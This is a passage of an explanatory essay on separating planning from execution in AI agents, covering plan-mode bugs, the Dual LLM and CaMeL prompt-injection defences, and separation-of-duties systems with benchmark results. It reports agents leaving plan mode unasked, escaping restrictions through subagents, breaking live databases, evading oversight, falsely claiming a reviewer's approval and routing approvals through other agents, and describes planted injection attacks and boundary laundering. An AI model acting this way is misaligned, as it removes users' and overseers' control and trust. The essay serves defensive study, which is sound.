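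Staff gave a related explanation in another thread, *Opus 4.6 writing code in plan mode*. When a user returns to plan mode just after having the agent write code, the context contains a long record of editing, which makes the model more likely to keep editing. Lim and Neo's test sessions also began with a record of editing.

Ambiguous requests add to the difficulty. One user complained in *Plan mode executes on ambiguous phrasing* that the agent took a request to update the plan as permission to carry it out. The user suggested that the harness block edits until someone presses the build button. In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, Bhatt reported persuading the agent to write files in plan mode, and similarly proposed letting it write only to plan files. A staff member replied that plan mode could now edit only Markdown files, a common plain-text format. That limits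 the agent, but Markdown files include a project's documentation and often the standing instructions that agents read, so a planning agent could still change how later sessions behave.

**The mode changed without the user's consent.** In this case the model may follow its instructions perfectly, because the instructions have changed. In November 2025 a Cursor user left his desk while the agent was in plan mode and returned to find about 50 new files. The thread *PLAN mode switches to AGENT mode without user input, causes extensive damage* includes an analysis that he asked Cursor's agent to write. The analysis cites a message telling the agent to implement the plan, which the user had never typed. An agent's explanation of its own behaviour is weak evidence, but Cursor staff replied that they already knew of plans executing without confirmation and were working on the problem.

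A clearer report, from April 2026, describes an agent that asked the user about the scope of the work, took the answer as approval, and called the tool for leaving plan mode. The agent received a message that the user had rejected the switch, then a system message that it was now in the mode for making changes. The user stepped in before it edited anything. Staff replied in *I can't believe this bug is back again* that the rejection and the mode update had probably raced each other, and that they were tracking a class of such bugs. They advised turning off automatic mode switching and adding "stay in plan mode" to replies.

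In this case, the model misread an answer as approval, and the harness then failed to enforce the rejection. The consent step exists because such misreadings are hard to eliminate, and once it failed too, the only safeguard left was the user's attention.

A user of GitHub's Copilot CLI asked the agent, in plan mode, to check whether an app's logs were arriving and to tell him what needed doing. The agent found a bug, left plan mode without asking and edited the source code. By the time he noticed, the change was in the project's main branch, the shared version that other work builds on. He agreed that the fix was correct but objected that nobody had asked him. In another Copilot report, the user responded to the plan by telling the agent to implement the feature, and the agent did so while still in plan mode. Many people would read that response as approval, so this case is better evidence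 of a confusing approval screen than of an agent overstepping.

**A subagent had tools that its parent lacked.** Cursor also has a read-only Ask mode, which staff had recommended as the safe alternative to plan mode. In *Ask mode uses a subagent to bypass restrictions of Ask mode*, a user reports that the main agent, which could not run shell commands, started a subagent that could and told it to query a local database. The user stopped it by hand. Staff agreed that subagents should inherit the restriction and mentioned similar reports.

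Other tools have the same gap. Users of OpenCode, an open-source coding agent, found that it blocked edits by the planning agent but not by subagents the planner started. *Plan Mode*, from the documentation for the agent-building framework AgentScope, warns developers that the framework's plan-mode limits do not yet pass from an agent to its subagents, and tells them to restrict each subagent separately. In Claude Code, according to Ishikawa, subagents have inherited the parent session's permission mode by default since the July 2026 release. Missing inheritance is the easiest of the three causes to remove, because a programmer can write the rule once and test it without having to predict how a model will interpret a sentence.

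In *Codex edits files even "Chat" Mode*, a user of OpenAI's coding agent complained that it started making changes as soon as they discussed a project. The user quoted OpenAI's documentation, which recommended Chat mode to people who wanted to talk or plan before starting. The post gives no log or version, so the cause could be that the model didn't follow instructions or that the mode never restricted its tools.

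Like the Reddit posts, these bug reports can't show how often plan mode fails, because they don't count the sessions that went well. Cursor's prominence here may also reflect its busy public forum more than the quality of its software. The reports still show how a plan mode can fail, especially where company staff confirmed the fault.

Users also report the opposite failure, a false denial, in which a restriction blocks legitimate work. Cursor's staff confirmed in *Plan mode cannot edit plan files* that the mode sometimes lost the ability to edit its own plan. In *Explore sub-agents silently cannot complete file-writing tasks*, a user explains that read-only subagents could not save notes even to a temporary folder, so they put their findings in their final message. The parent agent's next step then failed because it looked for a file that did not exist. The user accepted read-only as the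 right default and asked only that the harness distinguish the project's files from scratch notes.

### A planner that has no tools for writing

One developer removed a plan mode because it was unreliable. *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (Bui, 2026) describes OpenDev, an open-source coding agent whose first version had four planning tools. One put the main agent into a restricted state, one took it out, and the other two created and edited the plan. The agent sometimes failed to call the tool for leaving the restricted state, and the system then stayed read-only until a person intervened. Conductor had a milder version of this problem, in which Claude behaved as if it were still in plan mode after leaving it. A September 2025 update fixed this (Conductor, *Improved Plan Mode*, 2025).

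Both faults come from a state that the model and the harness must agree on. In OpenDev's second version, the main agent never enters a restricted state. When the user types "/plan", or the wording of a request suggests that it needs a plan, the main agent starts a subagent called the Planner. The harness gives the Planner only read-only tools. Bui contrasts this with a check that refuses a write when the model attempts it. The Planner's context doesn't describe any writing tools, so it has no writing tool to call.

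The Planner explores the code, works out what has to change and in what order, and produces a plan with seven parts: the goal, the background, the files to modify, the files to create, the steps, the tests for success and the risks. It then returns the plan's location to the main agent, which shows the plan to the user. The user approves it or sends it back, in which case the main agent can start the Planner again with the user's comments. After approval, the main agent carries out the steps with its full set of tools.

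Bui lists three benefits: the system cannot get stuck in plan mode, the Planner can run at the same time as other subagents, and the main agent has to understand one planning tool instead of four. The design also addresses two of the causes behind the Cursor reports, since a Planner that misreads a request still cannot edit the code, and the software has no mode to switch by mistake. It does not by itself remove the third cause, because a Planner that could start an unrestricted subagent would have the same gap as Cursor's Ask mode. OpenDev fixes every subagent's tool list at startup, which closes the gap as long as the Planner's list doesn't include the tool for starting other subagents.

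The guarantee covers only the Planner. The main agent keeps its writing tools, even while the user is reading the plan. If it starts editing before approval, or decides that a request doesn't need a plan, the Planner's restrictions have no effect. OpenDev has a separate approval system for such actions, which the user can set to be strict or permissive. Bui's design makes the advice reliably read-only, but whether the agent waits for approval still depends on the main agent and on that setting. The Planner also saves its plan to a file although it has no general tool for writing, so the harness must allow some narrow exception, which the description doesn't explain.

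The redesign also requires the main agent to hand over more information than in Claude Code, because each subagent in OpenDev starts with an empty history. The Planner knows only what the main agent passes on about the earlier conversation. If the shop's programmer mentioned an hour ago that the refund page must keep working on old phones, the plan may omit that requirement. She might catch the omission when she reads the plan, and so might the main agent, which still has the whole conversation.

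Bui presents the paper as an account of design decisions and lessons, and he bases his comparison of the two versions on his experience of building them. That experience is good evidence that a mode can get stuck and that a fixed list of tools prevents this, but it doesn't show that users got better code or fewer unwanted edits.

### Whether planning needs a mode at all

Ronacher objects that plan mode is mostly unnecessary interface. People already talk to these agents in ordinary language, so he asks why he can't just ask the model to plan with him. He has the agent write a plan to a visible file and ask him questions, which he answers in a text editor, and he repeats this until he is satisfied. He found Claude Code's version less convenient because it put the file in a hidden folder. He concluded that without plan mode he was mainly missing a prompt, some reminders and a few examples.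 The only part he could not easily reproduce was the approval screen.

He notes that pi, another coding agent he uses, has no plan mode, and that the makers of Amp were removing theirs in December 2025. The bug reports give his objection some support that he did not mention. An agent without modes can't switch modes by accident or get stuck in one, and its users can't be misled by an on-screen label that the harness doesn't enforce.

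One reply is that asking an agent not to act can give inconsistent answers. Before plan mode existed, Wilfred Kasekende, a developer quoted by Sawers, added "Do not code, just make suggestions" to his prompts. This generally worked, but the answers varied in format and length, and he had seen other users describe similar inconsistency when they asked Claude not to act. Plan mode gave him more predictable answers and some security. This was in mid-2025, and current models may follow such a request more consistently. A saved prompt could also address his complaint about format, as Ronacher suggests.

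The better reply to Ronacher is that a mode can block edits, whereas a request to plan is only an instruction, like the one that failed to restrain Yue's agent. His argument is therefore strong against a mode that consists of reminders, which is what he believed he was examining, but much weaker against one that blocks edits. For a time, Cursor's users had a separate plan mode but still had to rely on instructions. One of them wrote in the April thread that he had to add "don't implement yet" to his prompts while already in plan mode.

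Ronacher's method also keeps advice and action separate. He reads and edits the plan before the agent acts on it, so he does by habit what the approval screen prompts other users to do. This suits an experienced programmer who reads every plan and can undo a bad edit with version control, which keeps earlier copies of the code. It would have been a poor safeguard for Lemkin, whose agent could reach a live database and had already ignored an instruction to wait.

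## Keeping the acting model away from untrusted text: Dual LLM and CaMeL

In most plan modes, the model that carries out a plan has also read all the text that went into it, some of which may come from strangers. A customer who plants an instruction in the kettle email has no access to the shop's payment system, but the assistant that opens the email does. If the assistant follows the instruction, the customer can use the shop's access without logging in. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) classifies this as a confused deputy attack in *The Dual LLM pattern for building AI assistants*. Such attacks were known in computer security decades before language models.

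### The confused deputy

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) tells a "nearly true story" about Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler, which translates a programmer's code into a form the computer can run, and could name a file to receive debugging output. Tymshare had given the compiler permission to write to a system directory so that it could record statistics there. The same directory held the billing records. One user named the billing file as the destination for the debugging output. The operating system checked only that the compiler had permission to write to that directory, so it let the compiler overwrite the billing records.

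Hardy wrote that the compiler "serves two masters". It had one permission from Tymshare and another from the user, and no way to specify which it was using. A list of forbidden file names would not have worked for long, because the directory held other sensitive files and some users might have had good reason to write there. Hardy's solution was a capability, a reference that identifies a file and carries permission to write to it. Users would give the compiler a capability for their own output file, and a user without one for the billing file could not direct the compiler to it.

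Language models make the problem harder because they can follow instructions from the wrong person, including an attacker who isn't one of their users. Hardy's compiler used the wrong permission, but it always followed its own code. Capability tokens like those in L3M would limit what the refund assistant can pay, but an instruction planted in the email could still lead it to make a payment within the limit. To prevent that, the shop has to keep the email away from the model that can pay.

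### Two models and a controller

Willison proposed doing this with two models and an ordinary program, which he calls the controller. The privileged model receives the user's request and can use tools, but it never sees untrusted text. The quarantined model reads untrusted text and has no tools. The designer assumes that an attacker may take over the quarantined model at any moment.

Suppose the shop's employee asks for a summary of the latest customer email. The privileged model requests the email, and the controller fetches it, stores it as $VAR1 and gives the privileged model only that name. The privileged model then requests a summary of $VAR1. The controller passes the actual text to the quarantined model and stores the summary as $VAR2, which the privileged model has it display to the employee. The privileged model never sees the email or the summary. If the email contains an instruction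 to refund $4,000, the only model that reads it is the quarantined one, which cannot issue refunds.

Willison allows one exception. If the quarantined model has to choose from a fixed list, such as "refund", "delivery" or "other", the controller can check that the answer is on the list and pass it to the privileged model, but it must never pass free text. He called his own solution "pretty bad" because it is complicated to build, it makes for a worse assistant, and one mistake in the controller could let untrusted text through.

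The Dual LLM pattern does not separate advice from action, because the privileged model both plans and acts, while the quarantined model only processes text for it. To the employee, the system looks like one agent that answers questions and makes payments in the same session. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026), a formal study of such designs, calls the pattern a separation of duty, but it is not one in the accounting sense because the privileged model can still both propose and complete a payment alone.

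The two kinds of division therefore protect against different failures. Dual LLM would not have protected Summer Yue's inbox, because no hostile email was involved. A planner without write access would have protected her mail, but the planner could still read a planted instruction and include it in the plan.

Dual LLM also protects actions better than it protects advice. If the employee asks whether the customer is due a refund, the quarantined model has to supply the answer because it depends on the email. A sentence planted in the email could change that answer from "no" to "yes". If the privileged model planned to pay on a "yes", the attacker would get the money without adding a step to the plan.

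### One request through CaMeL

Researchers at Google DeepMind identified a similar weakness in Dual LLM and built CaMeL (short for "capabilities for machine learning") to address it (Debenedetti et al., *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design*, 2025). In their example, a user asks the assistant to send Bob the document he requested at the last meeting, and explains that the document and Bob's email address are in the meeting notes. *CaMeL offers a promising new direction for mitigating prompt injection attacks* (Willison, 2025) explains how the system handles such requests.

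The privileged model sees the user's request but not the notes. It writes a short program, in a restricted version of Python, to find the notes, extract the document's name and Bob's address, fetch the document and send it. Because the model writes the program before anything opens the notes, no text in the notes can add a step.

An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program. At each extraction step, it gives the notes to the quarantined model and requires an answer in a set format, such as an email address. The interpreter stores the answer in a variable that the privileged model never sees. Dual LLM offers no further protection here, so if an attacker has planted a false address for Bob in the notes, the document goes to the attacker, even though the user asked for every step.

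CaMeL's interpreter labels each value with where it came from and who may read it. CaMeL calls these labels capabilities, but unlike Hardy's capabilities, they describe data and do not themselves grant permission. The labels carry over to anything the program derives from the data, so an address taken from untrusted notes is also untrusted. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) sets out the usual rule for combining labels. Anything that draws on both a trusted and an untrusted source counts as untrusted, and only people who may read all the sources may read the result. If Ann and Bob may read the notes, and Bob and Carol may read the document, then only Bob may read a message that draws on both.

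Before each tool call, the interpreter runs that tool's policy, a small function written in advance. The policy for reading notes might always allow the call, while the policy for sending email might require a trusted recipient. If the user's policies list Bob's address as trusted, the interpreter sends the document without asking her. If the address isn't listed, the interpreter can stop and ask, which gives her a chance to notice the attacker's address. A policy can also check the document's label to see whether the recipient is allowed to read the document.

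### Results with and without the defence

Researchers usually test such systems on AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 simulated tasks in banking, travel, workplace messaging and office work. It also plants instructions in the data that tools return, covering 35 attack goals such as sending a malicious link. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (Bhagwatkar, Kasa and colleagues, 2025) compared several defences using OpenAI's GPT-4o.

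| GPT-4o on AgentDojo | No defence | CaMeL |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks completed without an attack | 83.0% | 53.6% |
| Tasks completed under attack | 50.0% | 54.5% |
| Attacks that succeeded | 57.7% | 0.0% |

The CaMeL column gives the designers' published figures because Bhagwatkar and colleagues could not fully reproduce them. *Kairos* (2026), which presents a cheaper rival, cites the designers' own measurements that CaMeL used about 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens as an ordinary agent. *SecureClaw* (2026), which presents another rival, reports a new run of CaMeL's released code in which none of 629 attacks succeeded, but CaMeL completed only 29 of the 97 ordinary tasks (30%). The run therefore reproduced the security result better than the completion rate, though SecureClaw's researchers had to adapt the code and had an interest in the comparison.

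CaMeL's large disadvantage disappears under attack because attacks divert an undefended agent from its real task. Taking the averages at face value, CaMeL would complete more tasks overall only if nearly nine in ten came under attack. But that calculation ignores the damage from successful attacks. A shop might accept many unfinished tasks to avoid one $4,000 payment to a fraudster.

The zero in the table is weaker evidence than it looks, because a much simpler defence also stopped every attack. Bhagwatkar and colleagues tested a model that removes suspicious instructions from tool results before the agent reads them, and the agent still completed 74% of the ordinary tasks. They conclude that the benchmark's attacks are too weak. A filter that stops these attacks may fail against a more cleverly worded one, whereas no wording can add a step to a program that CaMeL has already written. AgentDojo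 can't measure that difference, so the case for CaMeL rests more on its design than on its score.

Newer models strengthen the case for a unified agent. In *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026) adapted AgentDojo for teams of agents and ran 949 attacks against each of five models. Without CaMeL, 36.1% of the attacks succeeded against GPT-4.1 and 1.5% against Claude Fable 5. None succeeded against GPT-5.5, which also completed 87% of the ordinary tasks. If every model resisted attacks this well, few developers would bother with a quarantine. But Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that the result may reflect the particular attacks in the benchmark. They cite a large public competition in which attackers who could adapt their methods had some success against every frontier model.

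The loss of performance from using the defence is also falling. On a second benchmark, which covers managing industrial equipment, giving each agent CaMeL lowered task completion by an average of 21.6 percentage points across the five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest. Most of the failures that Peters-Gill and colleagues examined came from committing to a program too early. An agent sometimes learns from a result that the task needs another step, and a program written in advance can take that step only if the model anticipated it.

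### Wrong values in an approved plan

Under CaMeL, a planted instruction can only change the value of a variable, as *CaMeLoT* (2026) puts it in describing a successor system. But a changed value can still do harm. If the planted text changes the name of the document but not Bob's address, and Bob has permission to read the new document, every check passes and he receives the wrong file. Similarly, a refund policy that checks the recipient but not the amount would allow the $4,000 refund.

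Information can also escape through the path a program takes. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) gives formal examples. In a Dual LLM system without labels, a planted instruction makes the quarantined model copy the user's private notes into a reply, which the program then sends. Labels on the data prevent that. But a program might send the number 1 if the quarantined model answers "yes" and 0 if it answers "no". Neither number comes from the private data, so neither has a restrictive label, yet the recipient learns the answer. *The LLMbda Calculus* regards leaking one such bit as unremarkable. It also reports that CaMeL's interpreter misses some of these dependencies, and that retries after a refused action can reveal more.

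Wrong values are a bigger problem for agents that operate a computer by looking at the screen and clicking. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapts CaMeL to these agents. The privileged model writes a program with branches for whatever the screen might show, and a quarantined vision model identifies what is on it. These programs used 41 tool calls on average, compared with about 5 in AgentDojo. The system kept up to 57% of the performance of frontier models on a standard computer-use benchmark.

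Foerster and colleagues found that an attacker could still steer such a program by disguising an advertisement as a cookie notice. The program already included a step for dismissing cookie notices, so the agent clicked the advertisement and went to the attacker's site. A policy helps little here because a click, unlike sending an email, has no fixed meaning. The researchers tried checking the vision model's reports against the page's underlying code and against a second model, but they could design attacks that exposed the limits of each check.

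### Instructions that survive the hand-over

The shop could also divide the work between two sessions and give the second only the conclusion of the first. This protects the acting model only if the conclusion is safe. A free-text summary of a hostile email can repeat the hostile instruction, and the second model will read it as part of its task. Willison warned in 2023 about feeding one model's output to another like this.

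Peters-Gill and colleagues demonstrated the problem with three agents, each protected by CaMeL but with no policies on data. A user asked the coordinating agent to message a colleague called Julie on Slack with a summary of all job applicants. The coordinator had one agent read the applicant database and another send the message. The researchers had planted in the database an instruction to email the applicants' details to an outside address. The first two agents kept to their programs. The coordinator then put the summary into its request to the messaging agent, whose privileged model treated the whole request as the user's instructions. It wrote a program that messaged Julie and also emailed the outside address.

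The researchers call this boundary laundering, because text that one agent treats as untrusted becomes trusted when it reaches the next. On their benchmark, 0.2% of attacks succeeded when each agent had CaMeL, compared with 12.9% without it, but all the successful attacks against CaMeL used this route. To fix this, they split the hand-over into an instruction, such as "send the provided content to the recipient", and a separate set of values that the receiving model can use but not read. The interpreter rejects any instruction that draws on a tool's output. With this change, none of the attacks succeeded, and task completion on the industrial benchmark fell by a further 3.2 points on average.

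No interpreter controls the last step, in which the system passes information to a person. The employee in the Dual LLM example reads a summary that an attacker may have influenced. If it says the customer has already returned the kettle and is owed $400, she may make the payment herself. Willison acknowledged this weakness and gave the example of a message that persuades a user to copy private data into a stranger's website.

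### Simpler designs: fixed plans and the Rule of Two

The plan-then-execute pattern is simpler and provides part of this protection. Del Rosario and colleagues recommend it partly as a defence against prompt injection. An ordinary agent chooses each step after reading the result of the last one, so a planted instruction can redirect it at any point. In plan-then-execute, the planner chooses every step before any tool returns outside text. CaMeL does the same and adds the quarantine, labels and policies. Without those additions, hostile content can still pass through the planned steps. Del Rosario and colleagues give the example of an agent that finds a company report online, summarises it and emails the summary to the chief executive. An attacker who controls the website can't make the agent send a second email, but can put a phishing message into the planned one.

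Plan mode in a coding agent sounds similar but lacks this protection, because its planner reads the project before it writes the plan. A plan-then-execute system can develop the same weakness if, after a step fails, its planner reads outside text to find out why and then revises the plan.

Meta illustrates its Rule of Two with an email assistant that an attacker could use to forward a private inbox. The developer can let the assistant read mail only from trusted senders, run it somewhere without private data, or have a person check any draft to an untrusted recipient before it is sent. Only the last option resembles a division between advice and action, since the assistant can read anything and draft a reply but needs approval to send it to an untrusted recipient.

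Meta also lets a session change its permissions partway through. An agent might research a topic on the open web, then gain access to internal systems once the harness has cut off its outside communication. Any planted text still in its context can no longer make the agent send out secrets, but it can distort the agent's answer. Meta counts misinformation in a reply among the less serious consequences of prompt injection, which is reasonable for an email summary but less so for an assistant that decides who gets a refund.

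### Who writes the policies and answers the prompts

The CaMeL paper acknowledges that users have to write security policies and keep them up to date. The shop would have to specify which addresses are trusted, who may read each kind of document and how large a refund can go through without approval. Loose policies let wrong values through, while overly strict ones block legitimate actions or constantly ask for approval, and users may stop reading the requests. Willison, who had worked on application security for two decades, wrote that any design requiring ordinary users to think about security policies made him "deeply nervous".

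Kolluri and colleagues, most of whom work at Microsoft, argue that such systems can reduce the number of approval prompts. Many products already ask for approval before every consequential action because they have no way to identify the safe ones. Labels and policies let the software approve safe actions automatically. On AgentDojo, a basic system of this kind needed up to 1.5 times fewer approvals than an agent without one, and completed as many tasks. They also object to the usual comparison, in which the protected agent gets no human help while the unprotected one acts as if a person had approved everything. They counted approvals in simulated runs, so their figures don't measure how carefully real users would review the remaining prompts.

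Their own system, Prudentia, builds on an earlier Microsoft design called Fides, which relaxes CaMeL's strict quarantine. Fides lets the planner choose to read untrusted text, but then treats the planner's whole context as untrusted and restricts what it may do. One agent can therefore act freely until it reads a stranger's email and then become mainly an adviser, which resembles dynamic separation of duties.

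Prudentia tells the planner about the labels and policies so that it can put off reading untrusted text until it has to. It can also ask the user to vouch for a piece of text instead of approving each action that follows. For example, if an email lists ten tasks, the user can endorse the email once and let the agent complete them all. Prudentia needed up to 1.9 times fewer approvals than the systems it was compared with. But endorsing an email makes everything in it trusted, including any planted instruction the user has missed, so she has to review the email more carefully than she would review any one of the ten actions.

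## Proposing without the right to execute: two measured systems

CaMeL and similar systems control what the acting model reads, which would not have protected Yue's mail. Another approach lets the model propose any action but gives the right to execute to a separate component, which acts only on proposals that pass a check. Two developers published measurements of such systems in autumn 2026. One system protects an ordinary computer, mainly through fixed rules, while the other protects live databases through a rehearsal and a second model.

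### Four roles between an agent and a computer

*Separation of Duties for Privileged LLM Agents* (Jing, 2026) divides the work among four roles. The planner drafts actions but cannot run them. The policy gate, an ordinary program with 17 rules, allows each action, denies it or refers it to a human. The executor holds the privileges and runs only approved actions. The auditor reads the log on a schedule and reports anything left unresolved. The agent cannot write to the gate, the rules or the log. Jing named the design after a historical Chinese system of government in which separate departments drafted, reviewed and carried out orders.

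It is hard for a gate to determine what a text command will do, because there are many ways to write the same operation. Jing's system therefore also accepts typed requests, which work like a form with fixed fields. Suppose the shop's programmer asks her agent to clear out old test orders. The agent chooses the operation ("delete") from a short list and fills in the full path of the file. The gate then checks these fields against its rules without having to interpret free text.

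Some actions involve a script the agent wrote. When the gate approves a script, it computes a digest, a short code that changes if even one byte of the file changes. The executor computes the digest again just before running the script. If the agent has altered the script since approval, the two digests differ and the executor refuses to run it. Each approval also works only once, so an agent that uses an approval to run a deletion today can't reuse it tomorrow.

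Jing added both properties after tests showed they were necessary. The first version checked only the description of a request, so an agent could get one script approved and substitute another. In a live test, two of seven such substitutions deleted a decoy file. After the fix, no substituted script ran. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval, but blocked all of them once approvals expired on first use. In L3M, Eisenach and colleagues similarly tie a human's approval of a build script to a digest of the exact bytes the human read, so any later edit cancels the approval.

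### What each layer blocked

Of the benchmark's 313 cases, 54 are legitimate tasks, 74 are openly dangerous operations and 122 are dangerous operations disguised to get past the rules. Another 31 tamper with approvals or reuse them, and 32 break part of the system to test whether it fails safely. Jing ran eight versions of the system, starting with an agent that executes everything directly. The main measure covers 117 of the disguised operations, because the other five could not have run on any version.

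| Version | Disguised attacks permitted | Openly dangerous operations permitted | Legitimate tasks refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct execution | 98.3% | 100% | 0% |
| Rules applied to the command text | 43.6% | 31.1% | 0% |
| All four roles | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| All four roles, with a digest check before execution | 30.8% | 29.7% | 0% |
| The same, inside an operating-system sandbox | 7.7% | 23.0% | 11.1% |

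The digest check made no difference to these columns because it addresses a different attack, tampering. It raised the share of tampering that was blocked from 61.3% to 90.3%.

The last step, from 30.8% to 7.7%, came entirely from the sandbox, which limits where a program can write regardless of the gate's decision. A sandbox does not separate duties, and it can confine a unified agent just as well. Jing acknowledges that crediting the four roles with the whole improvement would overstate their contribution. Only the final version includes the sandbox, so the experiment doesn't show how a unified agent would have performed inside it.

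The sandbox also caused all the false denials. In the raw results, the final version refused 11 of the 54 legitimate tasks, or 20.4%. Five of these tasks only read data, but Jing's simulation had wrongly treated them as writing it. The corrected figure is six refusals, or 11.1%, with a 95% interval from 5.2% to 22.2%. According to Jing, these six occurred because the gate's rules permitted work in some folders that the sandbox did not. Aligning the two lists of permitted folders would probably remove some of these refusals without changing who holds which role.

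The final row of the table comes from that simulation, so Jing also ran 94 of the disguised operations against the real sandbox. Of the 66 that gave a usable result, five took effect, or 7.6%. The simulation had also predicted five successes, but none of those five occurred, so the close match with 7.7% is partly luck. One of the real successes was a genuine escape that deleted a file outside the agent's workspace. When Jing switched the sandbox off, 45 of 88 comparable operations went from refused to executed, and none went the other way.

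All the percentages in the table count an "ask" verdict as permission, as if the agent had approved its own request. Jing chose this as the cautious assumption for an agent working unattended. In the real system, a request is refused if it expires before a human answers. The assumption may explain why the final version still permits 23.0% of the openly dangerous operations, since a person would presumably have rejected some of them.

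Testing uncovered four defects that nobody had noticed when reviewing the design. One was a programming error that made the gate refuse every request of two types, so the system looked safer than it was. Another kept the auditor from reporting some actions, because about 31% of log entries were lost when eight programs wrote to the log at once. A lock on the log file fixed this but made each write about 4.5 times slower. These findings come from a single Windows machine and one independent researcher, who had already submitted the paper to a journal when it appeared.

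### Telling the model to ask first

Jing also tested a much simpler alternative, instructing the model to seek approval before any dangerous action. Claude Opus 5, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and GPT-6 Astra received the same instruction and judged each of 150 cases five times. By majority verdict, Claude permitted 53 of 59 disguised attacks (89.8%), DeepSeek permitted 56 (94.9%) and GPT-6 Astra permitted all 59. Claude failed to execute one of 30 harmless tasks, and the other two models executed all of them.

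These results are not directly comparable with the full system's 7.7% and 11.1%, although together they appear to show a large gain in security for a modest loss of convenience. The models judged a selection of 150 cases, while the system was tested on all 313, so its rates are based on 117 disguised attacks and 54 legitimate tasks. Jing also used the majority of five answers from each model but a single verdict from the system. Claude's one failure on a harmless task came mostly from replies that the test software could not parse, an error the gate cannot make.

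GPT-6 Astra never refused outright, but about a third of its answers across all cases were "ask", a request for confirmation, and Jing counted each as a yes. A person answering those requests might have stopped some of the 59 attacks. The difference in samples probably can't explain a gap of more than 80 percentage points, but the counting rule might explain part of it.

The models were also inconsistent. Even at the setting meant to minimise randomness, all five answers agreed in only 48.7% to 71.3% of cases, depending on the model. The same command might therefore go through one day and prompt a question the next. This is a good reason to put the check outside the model. It is a weaker reason to separate advice from action, because a harness can also apply fixed rules to an agent that does both.

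### Rehearsing a database change on a copy

Fixed rules work best when an operation is always dangerous, but the danger of a database operation often depends on what else is running. Suppose the shop's programmer adds a new requirement to the orders table. The change is valid, and at a quiet hour it finishes at once. But if a slow sales report is reading the table, the change has to wait for the report, and every new order then queues behind the change. A rule based only on the command can't distinguish these two cases.

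PostgresAI's *PGAIBench and AAA* (2026) presents a division of roles for this problem. The company's chief executive, Nikolay Samokhvalov, wrote it, and the company sells monitoring tools and an AI assistant for Postgres, a popular database system. The letters AAA stand for the three roles:

- The Analyst, a model without write access to the live database, investigates a problem and drafts a change request.
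- The Auditor, a different model, reviews the request together with measurements from a rehearsal on a clone, a working copy of the database. It can approve the change, reject it or send it back.
- The Actor, an ordinary program, applies the approved steps and is the only component that can write to the live database.

PGAIBench, the company's benchmark, first measured what happens without this division. It put leading models in charge of live pairs of database servers under a heavy load of simultaneous queries. Acting alone, the models broke the databases 13 times. Claude Fable 5.2 tied for the top score, but in all five attempts at one task it violated an unstated requirement that the database not restart. Three of those attempts broke the live main server, and the other two stopped during rehearsal only because the results crossed a threshold that the model itself had set.

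PostgresAI then replayed the models' changes through the three roles. The rehearsal and the Auditor together blocked 12 of the 13 harmful changes and approved 377 of the 378 others. If those rates held in ordinary use, dividing the work this way would prevent most of the damage while blocking almost no harmless changes.

There are several reasons to expect worse results in real use. The replay was retrospective and in-sample, meaning the company tested the design on changes it already had. In real use, the Analyst would also respond to rejections, and it might find a safer method or merely a more persuasive description. With only 13 harmful changes, a standard 95% interval for the share blocked runs from about 67% to 99%. Several of the 13 also seem to repeat the same mistake. PostgresAI describes the 378 other changes as "safe or unclassified", so some of the 377 approvals may have been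 wrong. The company also has a commercial interest in the result.

The figure of 12 out of 13 also combines the effects of the rehearsal and the second model, so it doesn't show how much the second model added. The rehearsal can stop a change automatically, without a model, if queries fail, locks hold up traffic or the second server stops keeping up. A unified agent could use such a rehearsal too.

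Rehearsal can also miss problems. Grok 4.7 deleted indexes, which speed up searches, because the main server wasn't using them. Checks on the main server had found no problem, but a second server that handled read requests depended on the indexes and slowed badly. A clone can also be too small or have too little activity to reveal a problem. For example, PostgresAI says that deleting a table takes milliseconds on a 128-row copy but can delay a standby server when the real table contains five terabytes.

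The Auditor's job is to notice such differences, and the models that PostgresAI tried in this role erred in opposite ways. GLM-5.3 approved a change because it ran quickly on a clone with a small table, although it would have locked the table dangerously in live use. Claude Haiku 5.5 treated meaningless fluctuations in the clone's measurements as signs of danger and blocked almost everything.

### Self-approval through another agent

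A separate reviewer helps only if its approval doesn't depend on the proposer. In an analysis that Jing quotes, the company Kovrr says that separation of duties works among people because nobody can approve their own request, but agents can "by routing through each other". The shop's assistant might start a second agent, tell it that a $4,000 refund is legitimate and ask it to approve the payment. The log would show two parties, but the assistant would have chosen the second agent and supplied everything that agent knew.

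An agent can also skip the reviewer and report an approval that never happened. In *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild*, Zhang (2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions for the research organisation Transluce and found severe cases of evading oversight in about 2% of them and of overstating success in about another 2%. In some of these cases, agents merged code into a project's main version without authorisation. In others, they falsely claimed that a review agent had approved their work.

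False claims of approval are fairly easy to stop. In Jing's system, the executor checks the gate's own record of approval, so an agent gains nothing by claiming to have one. Routing through a second agent is harder to prevent. The proposer must not be able to choose the reviewer, write its instructions or control the evidence it sees. PostgresAI's design partly meets the last condition, because the Auditor receives measurements from the clone as well as the Analyst's description. Agents can't persuade Jing's gate, because it is not a model, but the study does not cover agents that collude with one another.

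L3M also has a second model, which has no tools, judge each risky action an agent proposes. An attacker who gains control of that model still can't act through it. The two models can also look for a reversible way to do the same work. If they find none, the software asks a human and shows the effect of the action instead of the raw command. Eisenach and colleagues require no review for actions that the software can undo.

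### When a second model is an independent reviewer

Even an honest reviewer adds little if it makes the same mistakes as the proposer. Suppose each of two models overlooks 10% of harmful changes. Together they miss only 1% if their oversights are unrelated, but still 10% if they overlook the same changes. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026) makes this argument about AI code review, calling a writer and reviewer from one model family "two samples from the same prior".

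The conversation a model starts from can also bias its review. In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) asked models to rate identical actions, first presented in a fresh conversation and then as something the model had just done. The models judged the actions safer or more correct in the second case, and in one test they were five times as likely to approve a code change that had followed a malicious instruction. Merely telling a model that it had written the code had little effect.

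The bias was strongest when the model had produced the action itself earlier in the conversation. Developers who test a reviewer on a fixed set of examples can therefore overestimate how well it will judge its own work. Reviewing in a new session is an easy remedy, so dividing the roles has a clear advantage even when both use the same model.

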